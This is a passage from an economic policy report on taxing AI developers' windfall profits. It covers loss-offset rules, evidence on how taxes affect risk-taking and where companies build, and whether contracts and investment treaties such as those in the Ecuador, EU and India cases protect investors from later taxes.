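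The third limit, in section 382 of the tax code, applies after a change of ownership, which broadly means that large shareholders have increased their combined stake by more than 50 percentage points within three years. Each year after that, the company can deduct old losses only up to its value at the time of the change multiplied by an official interest rate. If that rate is 3.5 percent, a company with $300 million in old losses that is sold for $100 million can deduct $3.5 million a year, so using all its losses would take 86 years. If the new owner drops the old business within two years, the company generally can't use those losses at all.

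The rules affect a failed start-up and a large profitable company very differently:

| Rule | Start-up that fails | Large company whose project fails |
|---|---|---|
| No interest on losses carried forward | It never earns the profit it would need to use them | It deducts the loss from other profits in the same year |
| 80 percent limit | It has no later profit for the limit to apply to | The limit doesn't apply to losses it uses in the same year |
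| Limit after a change of ownership | A buyer gets little from its losses, so they add little to its sale price | Its own losses are safe, but it gains little by buying a start-up for its losses |

At today's 21 percent rate, investors in a start-up would expect to lose about $3 million on the venture, while a large company would expect to gain about $16 million. A company that ran ten such ventures could deduct its losses on the failures from its profits on the successes. A venture capital fund with shares in ten separate companies couldn't, because each company pays its own tax.

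A fund's investors may get some relief by deducting the loss on their shares from other income. In 2005, Cullen and Gordon described a provision that let investors in small companies deduct such losses from ordinary income, not just from capital gains. Such deductions don't help investors that pay no tax, such as many university endowments.

The ownership limit is less of a problem for the leading AI developers, because it rises with a company's value. A developer worth $100 billion could deduct $3.5 billion of old losses a year. Anthropic's share sale covered only about 5 percent of the company, too little to trigger the limit on its own. These developers will probably use most of their losses if they become as profitable as their investors hope, but companies that fail will get no relief.

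### How companies responded to loss rules

Spain provides a fairly clean test of how a limit like the American one affects risk-taking. In August 2011, it stopped companies with revenues between €20 million and €60 million from using past losses to offset more than 75 percent of their taxable profit. Companies below €20 million kept full relief. Langenmayr and Lester compared companies whose revenue in the previous year was within about €140,000 of the €20 million line. They measured risk by how much a company's return on assets, relative to its industry's average, varied over three years. Companies just above the line took significantly less risk. They found no such gap at other levels of revenue, or at €20 million in the three years before the law.

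Companies so close to the cutoff should be alike in other ways, so this is good evidence of cause and effect. But they were small Spanish companies, and few of them resemble an AI developer.

Langenmayr and Lester also studied 84,222 annual records of listed companies in the United States and western Europe from 1998 to 2009. Some countries let a company "carry back" a loss, which means deducting it from past profits and getting a tax refund. Where companies could carry losses back one year further, they took 11.6 percent more risk on average. An extra year to carry losses forward, to deduct from future profits, was associated with only 2.4 percent more risk, and that link disappeared when the researchers controlled for more differences between countries. It makes sense that companies would respond more to cash now than to a deduction they may never use.

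Among companies that could probably use their losses to reduce their taxes, a tax rate three percentage points higher was associated with 13.9 percent more risk, as Domar and Musgrave's argument would suggest. The tax rate made little difference for companies that probably couldn't. The 13.9 percent figure seems too large to take at face value, since countries with high tax rates differ in many other ways.

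American states allow a better comparison. In *Sharing Risk with the Government* (2015), Ljungqvist, Zhang and Zuo examined 40 increases and 73 cuts in state corporate tax rates between 1990 and 2011, with data on 8,046 listed companies. They compared companies based in a state that changed its rate with companies in the same industry elsewhere. For example, after Pennsylvania raised its top rate from 8.5 to 12.25 percent in 1991, companies based there reduced their risk by about 10 percent.

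On average, an affected company's state tax rate rose by 1.36 percentage points, and its earnings became 2.6 percent less volatile over the next three years. Tax cuts had no clear effect, except on companies with little debt, which took more risk. Ljungqvist and colleagues suggest that lenders stop heavily indebted companies from taking more risk.

The fall in risk came mainly from companies in states with weak loss relief. There, each percentage point of tax reduced volatility by 2.6 or 3.3 percent, depending on how Ljungqvist and colleagues measured it. In states with better relief, the estimates were 1.0 and 0.4 percent, and neither was clearly different from zero. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant on only one measure.

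These results support the claim that companies take fewer risks when the state shares only their gains, but they provide little evidence of how much innovation would be lost. Companies reduced risk mostly by holding less inventory and turning it into cash sooner. They didn't cut their spending on research or equipment, although there was weak evidence that they chose safer research projects. A 50 percent windfall tax would also be far larger than any of the tax changes studied, and the sample includes only listed companies, which excludes most start-ups.

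### How founders responded

Cullen and Gordon (2007), in *Taxes and entrepreneurial risk-taking*, studied behavior closer to the decision to start a company. They used US tax returns from the mid-1960s to 1993 and counted people as risk-taking entrepreneurs if they reported business losses of more than 10 percent of their wages. They examined how the share of such people at different levels of earning ability changed with the tax treatment of profits and losses.

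NBER's research summary *Taxes and Entrepreneurial Activity* forecasts that cutting personal tax rates by five percentage points would reduce entrepreneurial activity by more than 20 percent. It also forecasts that paying rebates to unincorporated businesses whose losses exceed their owners' taxable income would raise entrepreneurial activity by 50 percent.

The first forecast, that a cut in personal tax rates would make starting a business less attractive, follows from how owners could use the tax rules at the time. A founder could leave a new business unincorporated while it lost money, deduct the losses from other income at a personal rate of, say, 35 percent, and incorporate once it made a profit. Cullen and Gordon estimated that a small company's profits then faced a total tax of about 17 percent. The state therefore bore a larger share of the losses than it took of the gains, and a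 cut in personal rates reduced the share of losses it bore.

The rebate forecast is the nearest thing to an estimate of what refunds would do for start-ups, but it is sensitive to assumptions. In other versions of the model, the increase ranges from 20 percent to more than 100 percent, depending on the assumptions about founders' aversion to risk and the other advantages of incorporating. No government had paid such rebates during the period, so their effect had to be inferred from other tax changes. AI companies that need billions of dollars from outside investors also can't usually operate as unincorporated businesses.

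### Why governments rarely pay refunds

Few governments pay refunds for losses, despite the potential benefits. Korinek and Lockwood say that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice. The most obvious difficulty is fraud. With a 50 percent refund, someone who invents $10 million of costs receives $5 million in cash and can close the company before an auditor arrives. When companies can only carry losses forward, invented costs are worth nothing until the company has real profits to deduct them from. Carrying losses back is also fairly safe, because a company can't get back more than it has already paid, but for the same reason it doesn't help a start-up.

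Some abuses would involve real spending. Under a 50 percent tax with refunds, the owner of an AI developer could charge a holiday to the company as a business trip, and the state would pay half. Companies could also set artificial prices between themselves. Suppose the developer's cloud supplier is taxed at only 21 percent. If the supplier raises its price by $1, it pays 21 cents more tax and the developer gets 50 cents from the state, so together they gain 29 cents. This would be tempting where the supplier also owns part of the developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

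Still, refunds for AI companies might be easier to police than most. Much of their spending goes on wages and on compute from a few large suppliers, and both leave records that the tax office can check. A government could limit refunds to those costs, although founders who worked without pay would then get no relief for their effort.

Refunds also expose the state to large losses, because it pays years before it collects anything. Refunding half of OpenAI's reported operating loss for 2025 alone would have cost more than $10 billion. Spreading the money over many ventures reduces this risk only if they fail independently. If they do, a state with a 50 percent share in 100 ventures like the one above would lose money about 32 percent of the time, and with 1,000 ventures about 4 percent of the time. But AI companies buy the same chips and sell to similar customers, so a fall in demand could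 make hundreds of them fail at once, probably when the government was already losing tax revenue from the rest of the industry.

Refusing refunds also has a cost, although government budgets don't record it. *The Efficiency Loss of Capital Income Taxation under Imperfect Loss Offset Provisions* simulates a 40 percent tax on capital income and finds that, without relief for losses, society would waste more than 60 cents for each dollar raised. The simulation assumes the government handles market risk as well as private investors do. If it handles risk worse, refunds would be less valuable.

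### What would settle the matter for AI

The most useful missing data are how often AI ventures fail and how much the successful ones earn. Small differences in these figures matter. If the example venture had a 12 percent chance of success instead of 10 percent, investors would accept a tax rate of up to 33 percent without refunds, rather than 18 percent. Venture capital funds could supply much of this information by releasing the results of all their AI investments, including the failures.

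Tax records could show how much of their losses AI companies eventually use, and how long it takes them. If most of the unused losses belong to companies that closed, paying interest on losses or dropping the 80 percent limit would do little for start-ups, and only refunds would help. If most belong to companies that later became profitable, those cheaper reforms might be enough.

The best test would be for a government to refund the losses of AI companies below a certain size, and for researchers to compare companies just below the limit with those just above it, as Langenmayr and Lester did in Spain. To capture the effect on new companies, researchers would also have to compare how many people founded AI companies in that country and in similar countries without refunds. If refunds led to many more start-ups or to more ambitious projects, that would suggest a windfall tax without refunds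 does serious damage. If refunds changed little, investors may be less sensitive to the tax on success than assumed in this arithmetic.

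## Whether and where to build: average and marginal tax rates

A tax can lead a company to build in another country even if the government refunds losses in full. Economists use two tax rates to separate this effect from the tax's effect on how much a company invests.

The marginal effective tax rate is the share of the pre-tax return that a tax takes from an investment that just breaks even. It governs how much a company invests at a site it has already chosen, because the company keeps adding servers until the last ones barely pay for themselves. The average effective tax rate is the share taken from a profitable project as a whole. It governs all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a data center in a country or serve customers there from abroad, because the company compares the total profit it would keep under each option.

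### How the two rates are related

Devereux and Griffith, in *Evaluating tax policy for location decisions*, show that the average rate is a mixture of the marginal rate and the statutory rate, which is the rate written in the law. Devereux (2003), in *Measuring Taxes on Income from Capital*, gives the formula. Let p be the project's pre-tax return, c the lowest pre-tax return that breaks even after tax, e the marginal rate and T the statutory rate. Leaving out shareholders' personal taxes:

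average rate = (c/p) × e + (1 − c/p) × T

The first c points of return are taxed at the marginal rate. The company has no deductions left to set against returns above c, so those are taxed at the full statutory rate. As the project becomes more profitable, c/p shrinks toward zero and the average rate approaches the statutory rate.

Take a pure rent tax of 50 percent and a normal return of 5 percent. A project that returns 5 percent pays nothing, so the marginal rate is zero. A project that returns 20 percent has a rent of 15 points and pays 7.5, which is 37.5 percent of its return. An ordinary profits tax of 25 percent, with no relief for the return that shareholders require, has a marginal rate of 25 percent and takes the same share at every level of profit:

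| Pre-tax return | Average rate, 50% rent tax | Average rate, 25% ordinary profits tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% |
| 100% | 47.5% | 25% |

A country that replaced the ordinary tax with the rent tax would encourage investments that earn little. But it would become less attractive to projects that could go elsewhere and would return more than 10 percent, as AI investors hope theirs will. De Mooij and Devereux (2016) found a related result when they simulated an allowance for corporate equity in Europe. The allowance, which exempts the normal return, made people better off as long as governments didn't raise the corporate tax rate to pay for it.

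Actual tax systems also rank differently on the two measures. Bares, Devereux and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location*, calculate both rates for 34 rich countries under the rules of 2019, for an investment that returns 20 percent when the real interest rate is 5 percent. Six of the countries show the range:

| Country | Statutory rate | Average rate | Marginal rate |
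|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 26.1% | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Germany | 30.9% | 28.4% | 23.3% |
| France | 32.0% | 25.2% | 6.4% |
| United States | 28.7% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Ireland | 12.5% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| Lithuania | 15.0% | 10.5% | −3.5% |

The marginal rates in the table are shares of the pre-tax return. Bares and colleagues instead divide the tax by the after-tax return, which gives 56 percent for Canada.

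The United States taxed a break-even investment less than Ireland did, but taxed an investment with a 20 percent return twice as heavily. It let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, which removes most of the tax on a break-even investment but matters much less for a very profitable one. A company might therefore have been more willing to expand an American site than an Irish one, but still have preferred Ireland for a new, highly profitable operation.

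Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) explain in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* that Congress made the immediate deduction permanent in 2025. The OECD's *Corporate effective tax rates* shows the US marginal rate falling by 6.6 percentage points that year. Its main figures leave out special tax breaks for research and intellectual property, so an AI developer's true rates could be lower.

### Why a company may choose the less productive site

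Suppose a data center would earn a profit of 100 in a country that takes 25 percent of profits in tax, and 92 in a country that takes 15 percent. The company would keep 75 in the first country and 78.2 in the second, so it builds in the second. It would make the same choice as long as its profit there was above about 88.2.

The company gains 3.2 from its choice and the second government collects 13.8, but the first government loses 25. The three together are 8 worse off, which is the difference in pre-tax profit. Bares and colleagues use this difference to measure the social cost of a tax that distorts location.

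Taxing only rent would make both marginal rates zero, but it wouldn't prevent this, as the earlier example of a project that moved abroad shows.

### Which AI profits can move

How much a country can tax a company before it leaves depends on how much of its rent the company would lose by moving. Suppose a developer could earn a rent of 20 by running its model anywhere, and another 10 by running it at a site with unusually cheap power. If other countries don't tax the rent, the country with the cheap power can take up to 10 of the 30, or 33 percent. If the others tax it at 15 percent, the developer would keep only 17 elsewhere, so the limit rises to 13, or 43 percent.

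The country could also collect nearly all of the extra 10 by charging for the site, for example by auctioning the grid connection. A site charge works better than a single tax rate when developers differ in how much they could earn elsewhere. A developer that could earn a rent of 40 in other countries would earn 50 at this site, but a 33 percent tax would leave it only 33.5, so it would go to a country that charges nothing and keep 40. It would stay if the country instead charged slightly less than 10 for the site.

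AI companies have several sources of profit, and some are easier to move than others:

- Power, land and grid connections stay where they are. But the landowner or the electricity company may charge the developer more for a good site, and then a tax on the developer misses that part of the rent.
- Customers also stay, but a company can often serve them from another country. A tax based on where people use the AI can reach this profit wherever the data center stands.
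- Trained models, algorithms and software can move almost freely. A company can copy a model to a data center abroad or sell the rights to a foreign subsidiary.
- Research teams are in between. Researchers can emigrate, but a company that moves its laboratory loses the advantage of being near other laboratories.
- A finished data center is hard to move, although the owner can ship its chips elsewhere. The profit it earns is largely a quasi-rent, so taxing it heavily would discourage the next one.

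A company with mobile rents may be able to report its profit in a tax haven without moving its engineers or servers. The statutory rate matters most for that decision. In *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms*, Ferrari, Laffitte and colleagues (2022) estimate that profits shifted on paper respond three times as strongly to taxes as the tax base does. Wamhoff and colleagues expect AI companies to use tax havens, as other technology companies do, if the law continues to allow it.

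In the model by Bares and colleagues, a multinational shifts about 23 percent of its US taxable profit to a zero-tax haven. This cuts its average US tax rate from 21.9 to 16.9 percent, or to 19.4 percent after including the cost of shifting. Companies shift more profit out of high-tax countries, which narrows the gaps between countries' average tax rates, so taxes distort where companies locate their operations less. A government that stops profit shifting therefore collects more tax but gives companies a stronger reason to move their operations elsewhere.

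The global minimum tax shows the same trade-off. In 2021, more than 140 countries agreed to a 15 percent minimum for multinationals with revenue above €750 million. The minimum exempts an amount based on a company's payroll and physical assets, so it falls mainly on rents, including those from intellectual property. Bares and colleagues estimate that it would slightly widen the differences in average rates and reduce investment by 3.2 to 11.2 percent. They assume investment mostly in buildings and machinery, so the result could differ for a company whose main asset is an AI model.

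### How strongly taxes affect where companies build

*Taxes and the location of production* (1998), also by Devereux and Griffith, tests the theory on American companies that could produce in Britain, France or Germany. If Britain's average tax rate rose by one percentage point, the chance that a company that had already decided to produce in Europe would choose Britain fell by about one point. The effect was about three quarters of a point for Germany and one third of a point for France.

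*The impact of corporate taxation on the location of capital* (Devereux and Griffith, 2002) adds that the average rate had a significant effect on this choice and the marginal rate did not, as the theory predicts. Taxes had no significant effect on whether a company produced in Europe at all. Companies also preferred to be near others in their industry that did research. For AI, this suggests that a tax difference could affect which of two similar countries a company chooses, but might not be enough to make it move a laboratory away from its rivals.

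Governments seem to believe that companies choose in this way. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2001) studied 21 countries from 1983 to 1999 and found that they responded to one another's marginal rates, but more strongly to statutory and average rates.

A larger body of research looks at foreign direct investment, the money that companies put into businesses they control abroad. *Taxation and foreign direct investment* (de Mooij and Ederveen, 2001) averaged the results of 25 studies and found that a tax rate one percentage point higher was associated with 3.3 percent less foreign direct investment. *What a difference does it make?* (de Mooij and Ederveen, 2006) used 427 estimates and found a mean of 3.7 percent and a median of 2.9 percent, though only about half of the estimates were statistically significant. *FDI and Taxation* (Feld and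 Heckemeyer, 2011) collected 704 estimates and found a median of 2.5 percent. At that median, raising a tax rate from 20 to 25 percent would cut foreign direct investment by roughly 12 percent.

The true effect on building is probably smaller. Feld and Heckemeyer found signs of publication bias, and found that studies of whole countries gave larger effects than studies of individual companies. Foreign direct investment is also a poor measure of construction. It includes an American company's purchase of an existing data center in Sweden, which adds no computing capacity there, but excludes money the company borrows from a Swedish bank to build a new one. De Mooij and Ederveen cite an OECD estimate that mergers and acquisitions made up about 80 percent of foreign direct investment flows in rich countries in 2000.

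Many studies measure a company's tax rate by dividing the tax it paid by its profit. A company that builds several data centers in a year gets large deductions that lower its tax bill. Researchers who overlook this would wrongly conclude that the low tax caused the investment.

Devereux and Griffith don't give a single figure because the studies measure different things. One study they review found that cutting a country's tax rate from 20 to 10 percent would raise the capital that American companies held there by 65 percent. Another took more account of wages, infrastructure and political risk, and found no significant effect of tax. Results for research laboratories, which may be closer to AI development, are just as mixed. A study of US tax reforms in the 1980s concluded that they probably did little to move American companies' research, while a comparison of several countries found that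 research moved readily in response to taxes.

### Whether tax breaks decide data center sites

Evidence about factories may not apply to data centers. A data center can serve distant customers, so its owner has more sites to choose from, but it needs a large supply of power, which rules out many sites.

American states compete for data centers, often by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Suppose a data center holds $1 billion of servers, replaces them every five years and draws 30 megawatts. An exemption from a 6 percent sales tax would save it $60 million each time it bought servers, or about $12 million a year. In a state without the exemption, electricity would have to be about 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper to make up for it. So an exemption could plausibly determine which of two similar states a company chooses. But companies also claim exemptions in states they would have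 chosen anyway, so a cluster of data centers in a state with generous tax breaks doesn't show that the tax breaks attracted them.

Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their data center incentives or attach conditions to them, while Virginia has approved a tax on data center electricity. They warn that taxes on power or water could lead AI companies to look for cheaper locations, including abroad. Once a company has chosen a site, leaving can be expensive. For up to 12 years, Ohio makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less.

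Lautz and colleagues argue that the Warner and Wyden proposals could drive data centers overseas, but they don't estimate how many would go. Warner's bill, which would stop most AI data centers from deducting the full cost of equipment immediately, seems to give companies little incentive to leave. Suppose a company had to deduct $100 of equipment in five equal yearly parts, starting at once. At a 21 percent tax rate and 5 percent interest, the delay would cost it about $1.90 in today's money. If the equipment brought in receipts worth $200 today, the company's after-tax gain would fall from $79 to about $77. A foreign site taxed as the United States taxes data centers now would become the more profitable choice only if its gain was already within about 2.4 percent of the American site's.

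Lautz and colleagues describe the bill as mainly a change in timing, and they expect it to reduce federal revenue from 2034. Wyden's tax on gross receipts could affect where companies build much more, because they would owe it regardless of their costs.

### What would settle the question

The shortlists of sites that companies draw up before they build would be the most direct evidence of how taxes affect where they build. If a state required applicants for tax breaks to disclose the other sites they were considering and the profit they expected at each, researchers could see how often taxes reversed the ranking of sites by profit. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate how close they were to building elsewhere, so the state would need the documents they wrote before they applied.

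Researchers can also compare Virginia, Ohio and Utah with neighboring states to study the effects of the tax changes. They should measure new computing capacity in megawatts rather than investment in dollars. If new capacity falls in Ohio and rises by the same amount in neighboring states, the change affected where companies built but not how much. Delays in connecting to the grid could hide the effect for years, because a company that has waited for a connection may build even after losing a tax break.

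After a large tax change, researchers could compare where AI developers report their profits with where they keep their servers and research staff. If only the reported profits move, a government could protect its revenue with stricter rules on profit shifting. If the servers and staff move too, those rules would not be enough, and the government would have to lower its tax rate or persuade other countries to raise theirs.

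## Whether contracts and treaties can protect investors from later windfall taxes

A government that wants to tax past investment can change an ordinary tax law. A contract or treaty may restrain it more. The government keeps its power to tax, but it may have to compensate the investor if it breaks the agreement.

### Stabilization clauses

A stabilization clause is a term in a contract between a government and an investor that protects the investor from later changes in the law. A freezing clause keeps the investor under the tax rules in force when the contract began. If the tax rate later goes from 21 to 60 percent, the investor still pays 21 percent. Under a compensation clause, the investor pays the new tax, but the government has to make up for the loss, for example by reducing royalties, extending the contract or paying cash.

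A compensation clause lets the legislature apply one tax law to everyone, but the government and the investor then have to agree on the size of the investor's loss. A freezing clause avoids that argument. After a few reforms, though, the tax office may be administering several outdated versions of the law at once.

Governments mostly give stabilization clauses to companies in oil, gas, mining and infrastructure, which spend heavily at the start on things they can't move. Andrea Shemberg's *Stabilization Clauses and Human Rights* (2008) found that the clauses in developing countries' contracts protect investors from more kinds of legal change than those in rich countries' contracts do. A large cloud company planning a data center could probably negotiate such a clause, but a start-up probably couldn't.

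Suppose a clause rules out a 50 percent tax on everything above the normal return. If the earlier $100 million project succeeds, the government gives up $245 million in tax. The clause reduces revenue only if investors would have funded the project without it, because otherwise there would have been no project to tax. The government usually can't tell whether they would have, and every company has a reason to say it needs the clause.

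For years, Chile's foreign investment law let investors choose between the ordinary tax, which might change, and a higher total rate of 42 percent, guaranteed for ten years. With an ordinary rate of 35 percent, an investor who feared an immediate rise to 60 percent would save money on average by choosing the guarantee only if the chance of that rise was above 28 percent.

### How investment treaties limit taxes

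In an investment treaty, each country promises to protect the other country's investors. Most such treaties let an investor take the host government to arbitration, where a tribunal, usually of three people, can order the government to pay damages. Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe (2026), in *ISDS vs. the Climate*, count more than 2,600 trade and investment agreements that allow this.

The rule on expropriation requires a government to pay for property it takes. A tax can break this rule, but generally only if it destroys most of the investment's value. The promise of "fair and equitable treatment" covers more, because a government can break it by acting arbitrarily or by defeating expectations it encouraged when the investor arrived, even if the investment still makes money.

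Many treaties have a tax carve-out, which typically exempts taxes from the promise of fair treatment but not from the rule on expropriation. Under such a treaty, an investor who objects to a windfall tax must show that it took most of the investment's value, or persuade the tribunal that it isn't really a tax.

### Ecuador's levy on oil companies

In April 2006, after oil prices had risen, Ecuador passed Law 42, which took at least 50 percent of the revenue foreign oil companies earned from price increases since they signed their contracts. In October 2007, a decree raised the rate to 99 percent. A company that signed when oil was $25 a barrel and later sold it at $65 would keep $45 a barrel at the 50 percent rate and $25.40 at the 99 percent rate. Neither rate allowed a deduction for the company's costs.

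Four companies took Ecuador to arbitration:

| Company | Ruling on the 50% rate | Ruling on the 99% rate | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occidental | Unfair treatment | Not in force before Ecuador ended the contract | $1.77 billion, later cut to about $1.06 billion, mainly for the loss of its oilfield |
| Burlington | Not expropriation | Not expropriation | About $380 million, for Ecuador's later seizure of its oilfields |
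| Perenco | No breach | Unfair treatment | $449 million, partly for Ecuador's later seizure of its oilfields |
| Murphy | No breach | Unfair treatment | About $20 million |

Occidental, Burlington and Murphy all relied on the treaty between Ecuador and the United States, which exempts taxes from some of its protections. The tribunals for Occidental and Murphy decided that the levy wasn't a tax in the treaty's sense, so they could consider whether it was fair. Burlington's tribunal decided that it was a tax, so Burlington could only argue expropriation. The tribunal reasoned that a tax on windfall profits is unlikely to be expropriation, because it takes only part of the profits and leaves the rest of the investment alone. A levy payable in shares, like the one in the Sanders bill, might be more likely to count as expropriation under this reasoning, because it takes part of the ownership.

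Burlington's contract also had a clause entitling it to be repaid for the windfall tax. After Ecuador seized the company's oilfields, the tribunal counted that right as part of what Ecuador had taken, according to OE Digital's *Court sides with ConocoPhillips*. So the clause had value even though the tax on its own wasn't expropriation.

Perenco relied on a treaty between Ecuador and France. Its tribunal, like Murphy's, accepted that a government could take half of an unexpected gain but could not take nearly all of it. To calculate damages for the period after the rate reached 99 percent, the tribunal assumed that the two sides would have agreed on a rate of 33 percent from October 2008, rather than no levy at all.

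Perenco also had to wait, bringing its case in 2008 and winning its final award in September 2019. IAReporter's *Ecuador ordered to pay Perenco 449 million US* reports that the tribunal also ordered Perenco to pay Ecuador $54 million for environmental damage. Offshore Technology reports that Perenco later settled for $374 million.

These rulings suggest that a treaty offers some protection against extreme taxes but little against moderate ones. Investors in the $100 million project could tolerate about a 20 percent chance of the 50 percent tax, but only about a 10 percent chance of a 99 percent tax, which would cut the average payoff to $23 million. A treaty that reliably limited the rate to 50 percent would therefore double the chance of a new tax they could tolerate. But treaties aren't that reliable, because tribunals don't have to follow one another's rulings. Occidental's tribunal objected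 to the levy when the rate was 50 percent, while Perenco's and Murphy's did not.

### Claims against Europe's solidarity contribution

The EU's 2022 windfall tax, the "solidarity contribution", was much milder than Ecuador's levy. It took at least 33 percent of the portion of fossil fuel companies' 2022 or 2023 profits that was more than 20 percent above their 2018 to 2021 average. The EU adopted it in October 2022, so it could apply to profits that companies had already earned.

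Klesch, a Jersey company that owns refineries in Denmark and Germany, brought arbitration claims against both countries and the EU in 2023. It is contesting €175.5 million in windfall contribution payments, according to the *Decision on Bifurcation* (2025) published by ICSID, the World Bank body that administers the cases. The claims rest on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors but has a carve-out for taxes. The governments argue that the contribution is a tax and that the treaty's exception for wartime emergencies covers it. If the tribunal accepts either argument, only the expropriation claims will remain, and those are the hardest to win against a 33 percent tax.

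In April 2025, a majority of the tribunal refused to rule on these objections before hearing the rest of the case. At that point, the hearing was scheduled to end on January 29, 2027. Meanwhile, the treaty has helped Klesch delay payment. *Legality of the solidarity contribution under international law* (Ostaszewska, 2025) explains that the tribunal stopped Germany from collecting the money until the case ends, and that Denmark suspended collection voluntarily.

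In December 2022, ExxonMobil instead asked the EU's General Court to strike down the contribution. A spokesman said the company was considering "future multibillion-euro investments" in Europe that would depend mainly on how attractive and competitive Europe was, according to The Irish Times' *Exxon sues EU in move to block new windfall tax* (2022). ExxonMobil has also brought an arbitration claim against the Netherlands, but over the closure of a gas field.

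The EU's highest court is considering the same tax in cases from Belgium, Ireland and Italy. On October 22, 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the judges, concluded that the tax is consistent with EU law. The judges don't have to follow his opinion, and a judgment against the tax would help ExxonMobil's case. Germany's Supreme Tax Court had been more doubtful. It let a company postpone payment while challenging the tax, as PwC's *Stay of execution of EU energy crisis contribution* reports.

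Advocate General Rantos regards the tax as legitimate because it is exceptional and temporary (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). The EU adopted it under emergency powers, which don't require every member state to agree. If the judges accept Rantos's reasoning, the EU might struggle to use the same powers for a permanent tax on AI windfalls, or for one introduced without a crisis.

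### India's retrospective taxes

India applied a tax further back in time than the EU did. In 2007, the British phone company Vodafone bought an Indian business by acquiring a company in the Cayman Islands. India's tax office demanded more than $2 billion, but the Supreme Court sided with Vodafone in January 2012. A few months later, Parliament changed the law to tax such deals going back to 1962. The tax office then used the new law against Cairn Energy, a British oil company, over a 2006 reorganization. It seized and sold most of the shares Cairn still held in its former Indian business.

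Both companies won in arbitration in 2020, and Cairn's tribunal awarded it $1.2 billion plus interest and costs. When India didn't pay, Cairn tried to seize Indian state property abroad, including apartments in Paris. In August 2021, India dropped the retrospective tax and offered to refund what it had collected, without interest, to companies that gave up their claims. Cairn received about $1.06 billion in early 2022.

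India's investment treaties restrained it, but only after years of litigation and a threat to its property abroad. They also protected investors from a change in the law when India's highest court couldn't. But while the Vodafone and Cairn cases were under way, India ended most of these treaties and adopted a new model treaty that excludes taxes, so later investors can't count on the same protection.

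### What protects AI developers in the United States

Investment treaties generally protect companies only from foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't use one against a US windfall tax, though some of their foreign shareholders might be able to. A Singaporean fund could try, because Singapore's trade agreement with the United States allows arbitration. But that agreement has an exception for taxes. SoftBank couldn't, because Japan has no such agreement with the United States.

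The US Constitution gives investors limited protection. Courts have rarely treated a tax as a taking of property, and in *United States v. Carlton* (1994) the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that applied retroactively for more than a year.

A contract with the federal government could protect a developer better. In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item called goodwill toward the capital they had to hold. When Congress ended this treatment in 1989, some of the banks no longer met the capital requirements. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed the banks damages. Congress could still change the rules, but the government had agreed to compensate the banks if it did.

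*Winstar* would be harder to use against a tax. The lead opinion distinguishes a promise to pay for a change in regulation from a promise not to tax. Refunding a tax has the same effect as never imposing it, so a court would enforce a promise of a refund only if the government had made it in unmistakable terms. An ordinary tax law wouldn't count as such a promise, because courts presume that such laws don't create contracts. The official who signed the contract would also need authority from Congress.

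The government has another defense if it changed the law for the general public rather than to escape its own contracts. That defense would work better for a tax on all large companies than for one on the few AI developers with contracts.

Congress could meet these conditions by, for example, authorizing the Energy Department to sign contracts with developers that build on federal land, promising to repay any special AI tax they pay over 15 years. A developer would still have to pay the tax and then sue for repayment, and some of the savings banks were in court for more than a decade.

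American states can bind themselves more easily, because the Constitution bars them from passing laws that impair contracts. The Supreme Court enforced a state's promise of a tax exemption as early as 1812. A written agreement between a state and a data center owner may therefore be hard for later legislators to undo, but it would not stop a federal windfall tax.

### India's tax holiday to 2047

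Some governments now make long-term tax promises to data centers. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until March 31, 2047, on income from serving customers worldwide through Indian data centers. KPMG (2026) explains that the companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, and that if a company owns the data center's operator, the tax office will accept that the operator's profit is 15 percent of its costs. The aim is to make large investments "less exposed to sudden tax changes," according to the Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026).

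Suppose a foreign cloud company's Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a data center. The subsidiary reports a profit of $15 million and pays about $3.8 million in tax, at India's corporate rate of roughly 25 percent. If the parent earns another $50 million by selling the computing power abroad, India taxes none of it. This is almost the reverse of a rent tax, because India taxes a routine return and exempts anything the company earns above it.

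The exemption is also less secure than a stabilization clause, because a later Parliament could change the tax law that contains it. The United States had no investment treaty with India when the budget offered the exemption, so an American company would rely mainly on India's wish to attract more data centers and on what India learned from the Vodafone and Cairn cases.

### Binding later voters and giving up revenue

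Critics of long tax promises object that today's government is deciding what later ones may tax, before anyone knows how much AI companies will earn. India, for example, will hold at least four general elections before 2047. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also mentions Uzbekistan, which offers AI investors tax exemptions and cheap electricity. The report warns that too many such deals could leave the public with much of the risk while companies take much of the return, and that countries may keep undercutting one another.

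Another concern is that people outside government have little say in how tribunals apply treaties. Perrone and colleagues, who campaign against investor arbitration, argue that companies can get a policy weakened or dropped just by threatening a claim. In the Klesch cases, the tribunal held its March 2025 hearing in private. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 5* (2025) shows that the tribunal later refused to let the environmental network CAN Europe submit arguments. Klesch and the governments had both opposed the request.

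Governments also bind later voters when they sell 30-year bonds, and few people think they should stop. But a government knows roughly what it will owe on a bond. A promise not to tax AI profits costs it the most revenue if the profits turn out to be enormous, which is also when voters would most want to break the promise.

A complete exemption is therefore a poor promise, even for investors. Ecuador's contracts divided the oil according to how much a company produced, and the state's share did not rise with prices. If it had, Ecuador would have had less reason to pass Law 42. For AI, a government could let companies deduct their costs in full and promise compensation only if the tax rate went above, say, 40 percent. Later governments could then raise the rate to 40 percent without paying compensation, and investors would know the worst case in advance.

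### What would show that investors value these promises

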